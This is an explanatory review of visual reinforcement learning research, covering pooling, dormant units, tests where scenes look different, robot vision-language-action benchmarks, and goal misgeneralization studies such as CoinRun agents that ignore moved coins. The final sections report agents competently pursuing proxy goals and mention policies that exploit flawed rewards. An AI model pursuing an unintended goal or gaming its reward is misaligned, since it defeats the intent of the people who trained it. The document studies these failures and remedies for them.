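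Pooling can lose information about where an object is. If a filter responds with 4.9 at one place in a 7 by 7 map and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.1 wherever that place is. A filter that detects pedestrians would thus give the same average for one on the left as for one on the right. Some information about position survives, because convolutional layers can detect position from the padding around the image's edge. Trumpp and colleagues saw the largest gains from pooling in games whose view isn't centered on the agent.

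### Larger images

Researchers usually shrink images before training, often to 84 by 84 or 64 by 64 pixels. With flattening, larger images need more memory and compute, because doubling the width and height quadruples the number of weights in the dense layer. With pooling, that number doesn't change.

Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, compared flattening and pooling on the 16 Procgen games. They rendered the same scenes at five resolutions, from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels, and used networks of three widths, with five runs per game. They scored each agent on levels it hadn't trained on, using a scale where 0 matches random play and 1 is optimal. The best flattened network scored 0.527, at 80 by 80, and its score fell with larger images. The best pooled network scored 0.674, at 112 by 112, which is 28% higher.

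Higher resolution accounts for only part of that advantage. Trumpp and colleagues report that the best pooled network scored about 18% higher than the narrowest pooled network at the standard 64 by 64 pixels. So the narrowest one scored about 0.57, which is still higher than the best flattened network.

The extra pixels helped most in games with small or distant objects, such as Starpilot, where the player dodges fast projectiles. An object that spans 1% of the scene's width covers about two thirds of a pixel at 64 by 64 and slightly more than one at 112 by 112. An encoder cannot recover detail lost when the image is shrunk, so the resolution chosen for a robot limits which hazards its policy can respond to. However, training at 112 by 112 took about 2.7 times as long as at 64 by 64. In harder games, even the flattened network benefited from larger images.

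The results on dormant units don't fully agree with those of Sokar and Castro. In the easier games, the flattened networks had more dormant units as resolution rose, and the pooled networks had fewer overall. But the share of dormant units was especially high in early convolutional layers, and it was similar in the dense layers of both kinds of network. The two studies used different training algorithms and different games, and either may explain the disagreement.

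### Frozen random encoders

To find out why units die in the layer after the encoder, Norton froze the encoder at its random starting weights and trained only the later layers. The first of these had 64 units, each receiving the encoder's 3,136 outputs.

Norton's explanation depends on the offset, which is the average input's distance from zero divided by how much the inputs vary. Suppose a unit receives two numbers that both stay between 99 and 101, and its weights are 0.5 and −0.7. Its weighted sum is always close to −20, so the unit is off for every image. Subtracting 100 from both inputs makes the sum vary between −1.2 and 1.2, so the unit responds to some images and not others.

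Pong has a bright background that hardly changes, so its images have a large offset, and a random encoder passes most of that offset on to its outputs. The median output offset was 27.5 on Pong, 2.9 on Breakout and 1.3 on Space Invaders. Norton subtracted the average screen from every Pong image and retrained the agents from the same starting weights. The number of live units (those that respond to at least 1% of screens) rose from 3–6 to 59–63 out of 64.

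The table gives the range over six networks for Pong and Breakout. Each agent made 50 million decisions.

| Encoder and images | Pong: decisions to reach a score of 18 | Pong: live units | Breakout: average score in training | Breakout: live units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, original | never | 3–6 | 15–27 | 9–26 |
| Frozen, average subtracted | 3.3–4.6 million | 59–63 | 21–24 | 30–37 |
| Trained, original | 2.8–4.6 million | 63–64 | 219–241 | 43–55 |
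| Trained, average subtracted | 1.7–2.3 million | 64 | 226–254 | 42–53 |

In Pong, subtracting the average let an agent with a frozen random encoder learn about as fast as one with a trained encoder did on the original images. The frozen encoder had kept the necessary information, since even on the original images a linear probe could recover the positions of the ball and paddles from its output fairly well. These results fit Norton's view that the problem was in the next layer, but they don't prove it.

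In Breakout, agents with more live units didn't consistently play better. Subtracting the average left more units alive, but average scores didn't clearly improve and stayed about 200 points below those of trained encoders. Norton also kept more units alive, between 36 and 46, by dividing the learning rate of the first trained layer by 49. Those agents scored lower than every agent with the normal rate, though the lower rate may itself have slowed learning. In an earlier study by Norton, some Pong agents reached expert play with only 3 to 8 live units, after much longer training.

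The learning rate matters because a single update can abruptly change the sum computed by a unit with many inputs. With the Adam optimizer, one update changes each weight by at most about the learning rate, here 0.00025. If all the inputs equal 1 and all the weights move in the same direction, the sum can shift by about 0.78 for a unit with 3,136 inputs, compared with 0.016 for one with 64. This could help explain why pooling reduces dormancy, but Norton's evidence for the effect of step size is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the offset.

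When the encoder could learn, it removed most of the offset by itself. In Pong, the number of live units fell to between 16 and 23, then recovered to 63 or 64. Liu and colleagues, who followed 1,000 units with small gradients in a different kind of agent, concluded that such losses are irreversible. Norton's result suggests that units can recover when the layers before them change, but Norton didn't test whether the falling offset caused the recovery. In an older Breakout experiment with trained encoders, Norton found that dead units weren't concentrated in the layer after the encoder.

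These experiments used small networks and three games, and most settings had one run per encoder. Three runs of the same Breakout encoder differed by as many as 7 live units. Changing the offset in the agents also changed the overall size of the inputs, so the experiments can't fully separate their effects.

### Agents that keep learning after deployment

None of these studies tested an agent that kept learning after deployment, so the effects of plasticity loss on such agents have to be inferred. If developers fix a policy's weights before release, later loss of plasticity can't affect it. The harm is then limited to whatever the network failed to learn in training, which could include hazards that appeared only near the end.

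An agent that keeps learning could still do familiar work well but adapt poorly to something new, such as a different type of forklift in its warehouse. Its average score might not reveal this until the new situation became common. Counting dormant units would be an unreliable way to detect the problem, because the count is only loosely related to skill. A more direct test would be to train a copy of the network on new images with known answers and compare how quickly it learns with how quickly an earlier saved copy does.

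Random sampling may seldom select rare hazards. If only the newest of 10,000 equally long episodes in memory contains a hazard, a random sample of 256 steps has about a 2.5% chance of including any of that episode. Wu and colleagues sample recent experience more often, using weights that fall steadily with age to a chosen minimum. If the weights reach zero after 1,000 episodes, the newest episode makes up 0.2% of the samples instead of 0.01%. But the agent then never trains on a hazard it last met 1,000 episodes ago, and could forget how to handle it. A minimum above zero reduces that risk but makes the newest episode a smaller share of the samples.

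Liu and colleagues note that resetting whole layers often makes a network forget what it has learned. In a simulator this adds some training time, but it could make a robot that moves among people dangerous. It would be safer to reset and retrain a copy away from the robot, and to install the copy only after it passes the same safety tests as the original.

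## Tests in which the scene looks different

A policy that has learned its task well can still fail when a scene looks different from those in training. To measure this, researchers train a policy under one set of appearances, freeze its weights and run it under another. The physics and the reward stay the same, so every action that was right before is still right. Researchers call the difference between the two scores the generalization gap. If an agent completes 83% of its runs in the original scene and 11% in the altered one, the gap is 72 percentage points, an 87% drop in its success rate.

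When only the appearance of a scene changes, results can differ only because the policy acts differently in the same states. Suppose a game character stands at the edge of a pit, and under the training lights the policy jumps with probability 0.95. Under new lights, that probability stays at 0.95 for half of the possible images but falls to 0.15 for the other half, so the policy jumps with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.55. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, prove that running a memoryless policy under the new lights gives the same distribution of results as running a policy with the averaged probability in each state under the old ones.

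### Scenery that predicts progress

A policy may rely on parts of the image that don't affect the task but happened to correlate with reward in training. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, named this problem observational overfitting and showed it in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. They rewarded agents for moving forward through 47 levels, then tested them on 11 others. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the policy highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures. On a level the agent has practiced, the timer is a good clue to how far along it is and which button to press next. Agents that saw only the scoreboard, and none of the level itself, still reached the full training reward of 5,000.

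Song and colleagues then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. Mean reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for a network with DQN's encoder layout, and from 1,130 to 1,250 with the Impala encoder. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gains are probably real. But the agents still earned only about a quarter of their training reward on new levels, so the scoreboard explained only a small part of the gap.

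A simple example shows why training doesn't remove such a dependence. Suppose the correct action is k·s, where s is the position of an obstacle. The agent receives s and the position of a cloud, which in the training level also equals s, and it computes

action = w₁·s + w₂·cloud

On this level, any weights that add up to k are perfect. Gradient descent from zero raises both weights equally, because the two inputs are equal, and stops when each is k/2. On a new level where the cloud is at −s, the two terms cancel and the action is always 0. If the agent trains on both levels, the weights must satisfy w₁ + w₂ = k and w₁ − w₂ = k. The only solution is w₁ = k and w₂ = 0, so the agent has to ignore the cloud.

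Song and colleagues studied a larger version of this problem, in which each level scrambles the irrelevant inputs in its own way. The gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. Adding layers to the policy reduced the gap, even though the extra layers didn't widen the range of functions the policy could represent.

The same study also tested how well networks could memorize levels when they received only the irrelevant half of each image. The network with DQN's layout memorized 30 levels but not 50. Impala memorized two but not five, and an enlarged Impala couldn't memorize even two. The enlarged network had the most weights but was the worst at memorizing, which may help explain why it did best on unfamiliar levels.

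### How many levels an agent needs

Procgen, the suite of 16 games mentioned earlier, generates its levels by computer, so researchers can train an agent on a fixed number of levels and test it on the full range. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the suite and varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000. It trained the agents with PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Every agent trained for 200 million steps, or 400,000 per level with 500 levels and 2,000 per level with 100,000, so any improvement from adding levels had to come from the variety of the experience.

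Agents trained on few levels did far better on those levels than on new ones in almost every game. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also improved the score on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that easier levels in a large set prepare the agent for harder ones.

In another experiment, agents trained on levels that always came in the same order, much as they do in an Atari game. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but a test with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general. Someone watching only the training score would have seen it rise and missed this failure.

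Larger networks generalized better in these experiments. But scores fell when Sokar and Castro widened a similar encoder in Atari agents, so the benefit may depend on the training algorithm and the games.

Procgen levels differ in layout as well as appearance. An agent that fails on a new level may have misread the picture, or it may have read it correctly but lacked the skill to get through an unfamiliar layout. The overall score can't separate these causes.

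### One change at a time

Other tests hold the task fixed and change only what is visible. *The Distracting Control Suite* (2021) adds visual distractions to the DeepMind Control Suite at several levels of difficulty. The stated reason is that agents had learned to solve the original suite as well from images as from exact measurements, while real-world robots still learned inefficiently from cameras. The natural videos in the Deep Bisimulation for Control experiments served a similar purpose.

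Cherepanov and colleagues break appearance down further in KAGE-Bench, a simple 2D game in which a character runs and jumps to the right. It contains 34 pairs of scenes, each pair differing in a single visual setting. For each pair, the researchers trained ten PPO agents for 25 million steps on one scene and tested them on both. A run succeeds if the character covers 490 units of distance, close to the 500 or so of an ideal run. The table shows averages for each type of change.

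| What changed | Success before | Success after | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 83% | 11% | 431 | 381 |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% | 426 | 338 |
| Color of the ground and platforms | 86% | 32% | 452 | 434 |
| Background | 90% | 42% | 463 | 323 |
| Distracting objects or characters | 81% | 56% | 414 | 397 |
| The agent's own appearance | 76% | 60% | 397 | 387 |

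With filters, the agents still covered 88% of their usual distance but succeeded less than half as often. A run counts as a failure even if the character gets stuck after 480 units, when it has almost finished. A score based mostly on progress would therefore make these agents look much more robust than they are.

Under new filters, lights or backgrounds, the trained agents completed the course less often than they would have by always pressing right and jump. Cherepanov and colleagues report that this fixed rule, which ignores the screen, succeeds 59% of the time. It earns a very poor reward, though, because every jump carries a penalty.

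The averages also combine very different results. When the agent looked like a skeleton, adding characters with 27 different appearances did not reduce its successes. When it was a plain circle, adding seven identical circles reduced its successes by 92%, presumably because the policy couldn't tell which circle it was controlling. Changing the background from black to purple also reduced successes by 92%.

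The "after" figures are probably optimistic because the researchers recorded the best score each agent reached on the altered scene at any point in training. A developer without the altered scene couldn't know when to stop training to get that score. The researchers also chose the 34 pairs after a trial with the same type of agent, which received a single frame at a time. Another type, such as one that receives stacked frames, might struggle with different changes.

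### Altered Atari games

The source code of most Atari games isn't available, so *HackAtari* (2024) modifies the games by overwriting parts of the console's memory while they run. It can, for instance, recolor Freeway and Boxing or change how Ms. Pac-Man plays.

Lazy Enemy Pong is a variant of Pong that changes how the opponent's paddle moves. In ordinary Pong, the opponent follows the ball, so its paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. A policy could learn to copy the opponent's paddle, pay little attention to the ball and still win. Against the lazier opponent, a policy that follows the ball should do at least as well as in ordinary Pong, but one that copies the paddle will move to the wrong place.

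A lower score in the easier game would be good evidence of this shortcut, but it wouldn't prove it. The opponent's movement is part of the game's dynamics, so changing it could also send the ball along unfamiliar paths. A cleaner test would keep the opponent's behavior the same and erase its paddle from the images. As long as the agent made the same moves, the ball would move as it did in training, so only the missing paddle could lower the score.

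### Robot policies that follow instructions

Many robot policies are now vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers start with a network pretrained on images and text, then train it to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In most of this training, the network learns to imitate recorded demonstrations and receives no reward. Tests of VLAs therefore provide a lot of evidence about image-based control but often little about reinforcement learning.

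In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested two policies they had trained by imitation. π0.5 is a VLA, while ACT doesn't build on a pretrained vision-language model. The benchmark has 28 tasks for one or two simulated arms and 19 kinds of change, including new textures, lighting, camera positions, object sizes and instructions. π0.5 was more robust to visual changes. ACT was largely unaffected by changes to the instruction, but this isn't necessarily a strength, because one of those changes replaces the instruction with one for a different task, and a policy that continues with the original task is ignoring its instruction.

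Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, tested GR00T N1.5, a VLA that also learns from demonstrations, on long household tasks such as washing lettuce. They ran each episode once normally and again with one change, keeping the starting positions and the policy's random seed the same. Under one change to the camera angle, the success rate stayed the same, but comparing the paired runs showed that 8 of 80 episodes had a different outcome. Four went from success to failure and four from failure to success.

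Tests with similar scores also differed in how the runs failed. Turning the camera by up to 6 degrees and blurring the images slightly each lowered the success rate by 18.8 percentage points. Of the runs that failed only after the change, 19% failed at the first stage of the task with the turned camera, compared with 36% with the blur. Each drop is a net loss of only 15 runs in 80, so the difference between these two percentages could be due to chance.

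Wang and colleagues kept only the 4 of 16 candidate tasks on which the policy succeeded in at least 12 of 20 normal runs. They left out two other VLAs, which succeeded in one and two of 40 normal runs. These exclusions are sensible because a policy that nearly always fails can't get much worse, but the results therefore describe only one policy on the tasks it does best.

*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 vision-language-action models on new tasks without further training. The models averaged 32.9% on tasks that resembled familiar ones and 7.2% on tasks that differed more. In the second group, scores were lowest on tasks that required combining several abilities, where 9 of the 12 models scored zero.

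One of the 12 was SimpleVLA-RL, whose developers used reinforcement learning after imitation. It had a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO, a common set of simulated robot tasks, but scored 8.0% on VLA-GAUGE, second to last. These results show that a nearly perfect score on a familiar benchmark is poor evidence of how a policy will handle a new one. They don't measure the effect of a change in appearance, because the two benchmarks use different tasks. They also don't show that reinforcement learning made the model worse, since that would require testing the same model before that training.

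### What reinforcement learning adds

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) more directly compares VLAs trained further on demonstrations with VLAs trained further by reinforcement learning, mainly PPO, under three kinds of unfamiliar conditions. Reinforcement learning greatly improved execution, meaning how reliably the robot carries out the movements, and moderately improved understanding of what the task refers to. Under visual changes, it did about as well as training on demonstrations.

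A policy that learns by trial and error gets into awkward positions that don't occur in demonstrations, and it is rewarded for recovering from them. But if every attempt takes place in the same kitchen under the same lights, the policy is never rewarded for handling a different kitchen or different lighting.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) supports this explanation. It trains π0.5 further with PPO after imitation training, rewarding success on the same scenes and instructions. The standard version's scores on two sets of altered tests, Swap and Task, stayed within 4 points of their earlier values, so reinforcement learning on familiar scenes neither repaired the weakness nor made it much worse. A version with specially designed training data kept most of its advantage after reinforcement learning, though the advantage shrank on long tasks.

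### Remedies

Data augmentation is the most common remedy, but it has to suit the task. Cherepanov and colleagues tried several methods on the hardest pairs in KAGE-Bench. Randomly recoloring patches of the image helped on seven of eight pairs, though large gaps remained. Random cropping and resizing stopped the same PPO agent from learning the game at all. CURL, DrQ and another augmentation method, SVEA, also failed. The researchers attribute these failures to changes in on-screen positions, which the agent needs to time its jumps. The two PPO results support this explanation, but CURL, DrQ and SVEA also use a different learning algorithm, which could have caused their failure.

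Another approach is to separate what an image shows from how it looks. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, split each latent vector z into content μ and style ε, and give the policy only the content. With μ′ for the content of an augmented copy of the image, the loss is

L = λ₁·‖μ′ − μ‖² + λ₂·‖z − rebuilt(μ′, ε)‖² + λ₃·‖predicted next μ − actual next μ‖²

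where each λ is a fixed weight. The first term makes the content the same before and after augmentation. The second requires that the content of the altered image and the style of the original together can rebuild z, so no information should get lost. In the third, a small network predicts the next content from μ′ and the agent's action. Wang and colleagues report better generalization than earlier methods on altered versions of the Control Suite and on robot arm tasks.

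In this method, the choice of augmentation largely determines what counts as style. If the augmentation changes colors, the first term pushes color out of the content, even if the task depends on color. The third term is meant to remove content that is irrelevant to the task, such as the agent's shadow, but a shadow moves predictably with the body, so keeping it doesn't make the next content harder to predict.

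Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, find the pixels that most affect the value estimate, blank out the rest and train the value network to give the same estimate as before. They also penalize the policy for choosing different actions on the original and augmented images. They report average improvements over earlier methods of 14% on the Control Suite with distracting videos, 39% on robot arm tasks and 69% in a driving simulator. These percentages don't show how much of the gap remains. The method also keeps the pixels that the value network already relies on, so if the network depends on Sonic's timer, the timer will be kept.

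More varied training has the clearest support. In KAGE-Bench, agents trained on a black background lost 98.9% of their successes when the background became purple, lime or indigo. Agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 18.8% on the same new colors. Agents trained with three photographs as backgrounds lost none when a new photograph replaced them. A background that varies during training stops being a reliable clue, as in the example with the cloud.

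Xiao and colleagues identified the situations in which the VLA π0.5 did worst, collected more training data for them and trained it further. Its score on new tasks rose by 72.4 points on held-out scenes. Under one combination of disturbances, its robustness score rose by 31.8 points, compared with 10.9 after training on a larger number of successful demonstrations that each contained only one kind of change. However, they chose the data to address weaknesses they had found with the same benchmark, so the gains may be smaller for changes that nobody has thought to include.

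### What simulated changes can miss

Designers of these tests choose a few changes in advance and usually apply them one at a time, but a real building may have new lighting, a scratched lens and unfamiliar furniture all at once. In VLA-GAUGE, the average robustness score was 16.5 when the combined disturbances came from one category and 2.9 when they came from three. Morgan and colleagues did find strong correlations between results in their simulator and on real robots, but only for policies trained by imitation.

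Most of the tests also score a policy higher for ignoring differences. The designers change only what they consider irrelevant, so the ideal response is to act as before. A policy that can't distinguish colors would pass a test that shifts every hue, but it would also drive through a red light. To detect this, a test would also have to check that the policy responds to small visual changes that call for a different action, such as a light turning red.

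Small differences in scores can also be misleading. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) reran the winning policy from a 2025 competition on 50 simulated household tasks, using the published weights and random seeds. On three tasks, the new scores differed from the official ones by more than 27%. They suspect that the simulator renders light and shadow slightly differently on each run and that the policy is sensitive to this. But each task has only ten trials. If a policy has an even chance of complete success or complete failure, two averages of ten trials will differ by at least 30 points about a quarter of the time. The results show that reruns aren't identical, but they don't establish that the images are the reason.

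Rasouli and colleagues also object that the competition's score depends only on where objects end up. In one example, a robot has to put three appliances in a cabinet and close the door. It drops one appliance on the way, gets all three inside, and leaves the door open. It meets three of four goals and scores 0.75. Their safety score gives no credit for a mishandled object, so the robot scores only 0.5. A test that compares only success rates would not detect that a policy drops more objects under new lighting if it still completes just as many tasks.

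## Tests of which goal the agent learned

A policy that scores badly in a new situation may have lost its skill, or it may be using that skill to pursue the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both failures in one agent. In a simulated 3D world with obstacles, the agent earned reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order, which changed from episode to episode, and lost reward for each wrong sphere. During training, a partner bot sometimes visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's observations upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they replaced the partner with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still avoided obstacles as well as before, but it followed the bot and repeatedly lost reward. It scored far worse than a random policy,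 even though its observations included the penalties.

Getting stuck is a failure of capability. Following the bad partner is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. In those situations the agent scores badly on the reward it was trained with, unlike a policy that exploits a flawed reward and scores well on it.

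*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to tell the two failures apart by comparing how well two explanations fit the agent's path. Either the agent was heading for a particular place, or it was following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever was in front of it. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed by this measure, compared with 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so the researchers judged their video-game agents by behavior.

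### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a Procgen game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives the only reward, which is 10, and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO and an Impala encoder on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the right end.

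The number of coins collected would, on its own, make this failure look mild. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested an agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.1% of them, but a simple program that switched at random between three ways of moving right collected it in 55.5%, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, the agent jumped against the right wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

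Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline: how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Agents that had never trained with a moved coin missed it less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin may have had some influence on them. Agents missed the coin far less often when it was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels, and larger shares helped further. Langosco and colleagues trained on at least ten times as many levels as Cobbe and colleagues had needed to close the generalization gap in Procgen games, but this variety couldn't correct the goal when the coin's position never varied.

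To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. The critic, however, gave its highest value estimates just before the wall, and its estimates did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

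### Why the reward cannot decide

A developer could train an agent on CoinRun with a reward of 10 for touching the coin or a reward of 10 for reaching the spot beside the last wall. In training, the coin is always on that spot, so both rewards give the same number at every step of every episode. The training algorithm gets no other information about the reward, so two runs with the same random seed, one with each reward, would make identical updates and end with identical weights. The trained network therefore can't depend on which reward the developer had in mind.

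*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation but conflict elsewhere, training can produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one. The proof doesn't show how likely this is, which depends on the features that the network and training algorithm favor. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal, or proxy, when it is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback. In CoinRun, for example, moving right helps from the first step of every level, while the coin matters only at the end.

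An agent can keep using a proxy even when it only roughly matches the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner. These agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

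Another game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy, but the test levels reversed this ratio. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

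### Color, shape and image channels

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, which suggests it had learned to look for color rather than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using more than 1,000 agents and 10 million test episodes. They noticed that shrinking the images for the agent made lines disappear about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze that removed this difference and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

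The likely explanation is how images store color. Each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent that has learned to find the yellow line through the green values can't see a red line on a black background, so it goes to the gem. A green line is as visible to it as the gem, so it may choose the line. An agent that uses the red values can see a red line but not a green one.

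In tests on black backgrounds, about half the agents preferred a red line and half a green one. Those that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. The choice of color channel therefore explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for color. This choice is arbitrary and can change with the random seed. Of another 512 agents, trained to reach a white line, only one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

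### Preferences and training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how an agent's whole training history affects what it pursues. Their agents learned from 128 by 128 color images of small mazes, using PPO and an encoder with DQN's layout. In each stage of training, the maze contained one goal object, such as a red cross, and no distractor objects. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, and 96 copies of these agents then trained on a second goal. They tested all 108 agents in 276 environments, one for every pair of 24 objects, and recorded which object each agent reached first in each of 100 episodes.

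The agents mostly had consistent preferences between objects, though training didn't require this. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, much like a chess rating, based on the agent's choices in three quarters of the pairs. Excluding near-ties, these scores predicted the agent's preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This average covers a larger set of 298 agents, including some that trained with distractors. It doesn't show that an agent's training goals predict its choices.

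Shape usually influenced the 108 agents more than color. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the color of the maze walls, had the weakest. If a feature appeared only in the first goal, agents still favored objects with that feature after 3 million steps of training on a second goal. When both goals shared a feature, agents favored that feature more strongly and learned less about the second goal's new feature.

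Brown and Young's model, latent policy gradients, tries to predict such preferences from the training goals alone. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training changes them. These numbers give each object a value v. With one object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Training raises the goal's value toward a ceiling, which is 1.43 in the fitted model, and changes the values of other objects according to their similarity to the goal. If the goal g reaches the ceiling, the value of any object x changes by

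(1.43 − v(g)) · sim(x, g) / sim(g, g)

where v(g) is the goal's value before this stage. The similarity of two objects is the sum of four fitted numbers, one for each pairing of a feature of the first with a feature of the second. For a red cross compared with itself, these are 4.516 for red with red, 8.882 for cross with cross, and −0.414 twice for red with cross, for a total of 12.57. A blue cross has a similarity of 7.87 to a red cross. If all values start at zero, training on a red cross therefore gives a blue cross a value of 1.43 × 7.87/12.57 = 0.90.

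The table shows the values this formula gives after three training histories.

| Object | Red cross only | Red cross, then red diamond | Red diamond only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1.43 | 1.86 | 0.60 |
| Red diamond | 0.42 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Blue cross | 0.90 | 0.73 | −0.24 |
| Blue diamond | −0.12 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

After the agent trains on the red cross, the red diamond already has a value of 0.42, so the agent has less to learn in the second stage. The blue diamond ends at 0.30, half of what it would reach if the agent had trained only on the red diamond. The blue cross keeps a value of 0.73, so the model predicts that the agent will prefer it to the blue diamond, even though the agent's latest goal was a diamond.

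The full model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% when the researchers left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last goal was correct for 77.3% and 71.7%. These figures come from the agents used to fit the model, but its error was almost as low for training histories it hadn't been fitted to. A version that ignored the order of the goals did nearly as well as the full model, so which goals an agent had trained on mattered more than their order.

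The agents in these mazes chose objects by shape, whereas those in the mazes of Langosco and colleagues appeared to choose by color. The two studies used different encoders and drew the objects differently, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed.

### Remedies and their measured effects

The simplest remedy is to add training levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy, but making these 2% of the total isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, agents kept heading for the corner until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a version of the keys-and-chests game, but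 only 1% in a maze where a dish usually marked the cheese. The agents received grids of yes-or-no values instead of images, so these thresholds may not apply to agents with cameras.

A small share of levels that separate the two goals can fail to teach the intended one, because ordinary training maximizes the average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of levels separate the goals. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return, so training that only gets within 0.01 of the best average may produce this policy.

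Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own. An agent that heads for the corner has no regret when the cheese is there but high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods select more of the levels that expose the mistake. The aim is to minimize the agent's highest regret on any level. The researchers prove that a policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best average return on any mix of the levels, assuming it can observe which level it is in.

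In the corner maze, all of the tested regret-based methods prevented the failure when 1% of levels separated the goals. The strongest method also edited levels and used an exact solver to calculate the best possible return. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of goal-separating levels tested, down to one in 100,000. Without the solver, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests, because it had to estimate the best possible return from the best result so far. Agents rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimated regret on those levels was small. All these methods also need a correct reward in the rare levels, and a designer may have given little thought to the reward there.

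Concept extrapolation doesn't need rewards from the new levels. Armstrong and colleagues recorded images from 50 CoinRun levels with moved coins. Their algorithm, ACE, produced two reward functions that fit the training data, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right end of the level. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each and chose the intended reward function, and the agent trained on it for another 100,000 steps. The agent collected the coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. An agent that maximized the average of the two rewards, without a human choice, collected it in 65.4%.

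This is a real improvement, but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Unlike the standard agent, it also practiced on levels with moved coins. The company Aligned AI ran the test itself and keeps the algorithm proprietary, so the result is hard to check.

Shah and colleagues discuss training several networks and asking a person for help when the networks disagree. This would probably flag the choice between a red line and a green one, since agents trained with different seeds chose differently. It would be less useful in CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues saw the same wrong behavior across seeds, because networks that all move right would not disagree.

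### Whether "goal" is the right word

Shah and colleagues treat goal misgeneralization as a kind of underspecification, in which many different networks fit the same training data and some of them fail on new data. Their definition requires only that a network's behavior in the new situation amounts to doing some other task well, whether or not the network represents a goal internally. One objection is that calling the result a goal adds nothing to the idea of underspecification. Shah and colleagues argue that the distinction still matters because coherent behavior can do more harm than random mistakes.

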